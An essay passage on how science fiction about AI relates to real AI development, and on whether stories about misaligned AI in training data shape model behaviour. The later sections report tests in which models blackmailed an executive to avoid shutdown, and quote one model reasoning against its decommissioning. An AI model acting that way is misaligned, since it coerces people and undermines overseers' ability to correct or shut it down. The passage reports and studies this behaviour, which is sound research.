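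Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance began in June 2013, too late to inspire *Person of Interest*, which had been running for almost two years. Garland says they came after *Ex Machina* went into production. While the film was being financed, someone accepted its walking, talking robot but doubted that audiences would believe a mobile phone could gather data about its owner. Garland suspected that the whole wave of AI films was really about surveillance.

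Snowden's leaks may have indirectly pushed *Person of Interest* towards AI. Plageman told Maass that people stopped asking whether the show's surveillance was science fiction after the leaks. He wondered what the show should become and thought AI was now the most interesting question. On this account, the leaks made the original premise ordinary, so the writers turned to one that still seemed futuristic.

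Older fiction also influenced both sides, sometimes as something to avoid. The makers of *Person of Interest* drew on George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. According to PRI's *Ex Machina director Alex Garland says love your robot* (2018), Garland's team found that even a little gold on Ava recalled C-3PO from *Star Wars*, a metallic finish recalled *Metropolis*, and white plastic recalled *I, Robot*. They designed her to avoid these resemblances.

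Real progress in AI was a third shared source. Garland and Plageman both mentioned DeepMind, and the *Transcendence* article listed advances such as self-driving cars as reasons for concern. Press coverage of AI had been rising since 2009. A writer and a scientist who read the same news could easily have begun to worry about the same companies without reading each other's work.

### What technologists took from the screen

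Nolan held the premiere of *Westworld* in San Francisco, and Semafor reports that the guests included Sam Altman and many other well-known people in technology. Their attendance shows interest in the series, but people go to premieres for many reasons.

In 2025 Nolan made a much stronger claim, that he had spoken directly to people in AI who were "basing some of their ideas on the reveries", the gestures that give the hosts in *Westworld* a way back to their erased memories. He didn't know whether to feel alarmed or flattered. He named no researcher, company or technique, so the claim rests on his word. Engineers who wanted to give an AI a better memory could also have started from psychology, which has long studied how one detail brings back a whole event. A paper or an engineer crediting the series would confirm his claim.

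Other borrowings are easier to confirm. The builders of the small walking robot openly modelled it on TARS, and Eugenia Kuyda has discussed "Be Right Back" in connection with her chatbot. Shanahan, whose ideas had influenced *Ex Machina*, now calls Nathan's version of the Turing test "the Garland test". Smith's *Imperial researcher talks about his involvement in the film Ex-Machina* reports that he also used the film's publicity to talk about AI at special screenings. He joined DeepMind in 2017. In GamesBeat's *Westworld raises uncomfortable questions about A.I., VR, and video games*, *Westworld* co-creator Lisa Joy described this kind of exchange between science and fiction as "an iterative relationship".

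Ordinary viewers are harder to study. Amy Acker, who played Root, told Maass that she hesitated when her phone asked to share her location, and Sarah Shahi, who played Shaw, said the series had made her more aware of surveillance. But both actors had spent far longer with the subject than most viewers, and neither was talking about superintelligence. People who already worry about AI may be more likely to choose a film about it, so to measure the film's effect on beliefs, researchers would have to randomly assign people to watch it or something else.

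### Stories as training data

Some researchers now worry about what AI systems learn from stories about AI. In pretraining, a large language model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it from the internet. The collection includes fiction about machines that deceive and kill people, along with arguments that real machines might do the same. In post-training, developers teach the model to behave as a helpful AI assistant. In that role, the model could act like the AIs described in its pretraining text.

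In March 2025, Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, set out the hypothesis that training an AI on text about misaligned AI might make it misaligned. His *Self fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (2025) called for experiments to test this and warned of the "dark irony" of creating an evil AI this way. A month later, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggested filtering "AI doom" out of the training text, though this might make a model less capable. The concern there was with text that speculates that AI will be hard to align, so it applied to the risk debate's own writing as much as to *The Terminator*.

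### The blackmail tests

The behaviour that drew most attention was blackmail, in tests Anthropic reported in 2025. Researchers gave a model an office task and access to a fictional company's emails, from which it could learn that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Several companies' models threatened to expose him. As *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) notes, the researchers had deliberately removed less harmful options and hadn't seen such behaviour in real use. Telling the models not to blackmail anyone reduced the behaviour but didn't stop it.

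In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in Anthropic's model Claude. They concluded that its safety training, mostly ordinary chats, had not prepared it for a situation where it could act by itself, so it fell back on its pretraining and treated the emails as the opening of a dramatic story. They thought it had "most likely" learned from science fiction what an AI does in such a story.

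They tested part of this by training a model on new stories about AIs that behave well. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described only difficult conversations. Training on these stories and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In another experiment, Claude behaved better when the AI in the scenario was also named Claude than when it had another name. This fits the idea that the model was playing a character, because the threat of shutdown is the same under any name.

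But good stories could improve the model even if bad stories hadn't caused the problem. The experiment shows that fiction can change a model's behaviour, but it doesn't show that the model learned to blackmail people from *Ex Machina* or any other story. Euronews (2026) reported that fictional stories about AI were the cause, although Anthropic, quoted in the same article, blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil", which is a much broader category.

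A competing explanation, given in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, is that the blackmail came from reasoning about instrumental goals. One model reasoned that its main goal was to serve American interests and that "my decommissioning would end my ability to do so", which is almost exactly how Russell would put the argument. We can't tell from the model's words which explanation is right, because it could have worked out the argument or copied it from somebody who had.

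### What happens when the stories are missing

A better test of the cause is to control a model's training data from the beginning. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four small models from scratch. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on text with nearly all discussion of AI filtered out, including characters such as HAL. For the other two, they added millions of artificial documents to the ordinary text, about AIs that behaved badly for one model and well for the other. They then gave the models thousands of scenarios, each with a choice between a safe action and a misaligned one. They had written artificial documents to match only some of these scenarios.

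| What the model read | Misaligned choices, matched scenarios | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The filtering result is the best evidence that writing about AI can make a model worse. The filter removed news and safety research as well as fiction, so the result doesn't show the effect of fiction alone. Separating their effects would require training one model without fiction about AI and another without safety research.

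The extra stories of bad behaviour had surprisingly little effect. They made no difference in the scenarios without matching documents. A model choosing at random would score 50%, so even the rise to 51% doesn't show that the model had come to prefer misaligned actions. After post-training, it made fewer misaligned choices than the model trained only on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that developers may find bad behaviour easier to train away if a model has already learned to recognise it. If so, removing all stories about AIs like HAL from the training data could make a model harder to correct. However, when the researchers added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, the harm persisted after post-training.

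They also tried fiction about good AIs, including classics rewritten to give the hero a kind AI companion, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI. The fiction worked much less well than short documents about AIs facing dangerous choices. Much of a novel is scenery and plot, and the documents were closer to the test questions. Kutasov and colleagues got better results from fiction, but they used larger models and stories that explained why the AI acted as it did, and they aren't sure which feature of the stories helped.

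### Why some researchers are not worried

Readers have told the AI Futures Project, which published a scenario about superintelligence called *AI 2027*, that such writing could cause the disaster it describes. The group replies in *Against misalignment as self fulfilling* that post-training will take up a growing share of the computing used to make a model, so future AIs should be less inclined to imitate characters they have read about. It admits that this is an intuition, since nobody has shown that a stage with half the computing determines half the values. Tice and colleagues and Kutasov and colleagues both found that the benefits of good examples lasted through later training, but neither team reproduced everything a leading company does in training. Turner himself told Transformer, for *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, that the danger was still "pretty hypothetical".

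Others doubt the tests. In a discussion of *Misgeneralization of Fictional Training Data as a Contributor to Misalignment*, a proposal for further experiments, one reader pointed to a critique that the blackmail scenario is too much like a story. The scenario does resemble fiction, since an executive's affair comes to light just as he is about to shut down an AI. The proposed experiments would ask models for a realistic prediction and test whether a dramatic setting still makes them behave worse, which would mean the habit extends beyond fiction.

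Without waiting for an answer, some people have begun writing stories for models to read. *Examples of self fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment* quotes the announcement of a grant for an "AI fiction publishing house" that offered to generate several thousand books about AI behaving well. The person announcing it had once thought the idea was a joke and was still working out how to get the books into the training data. Aaron Silverbook's team at Hyperstition has since supplied Tice and colleagues with hundreds of thousands of stories for some of their experiments.
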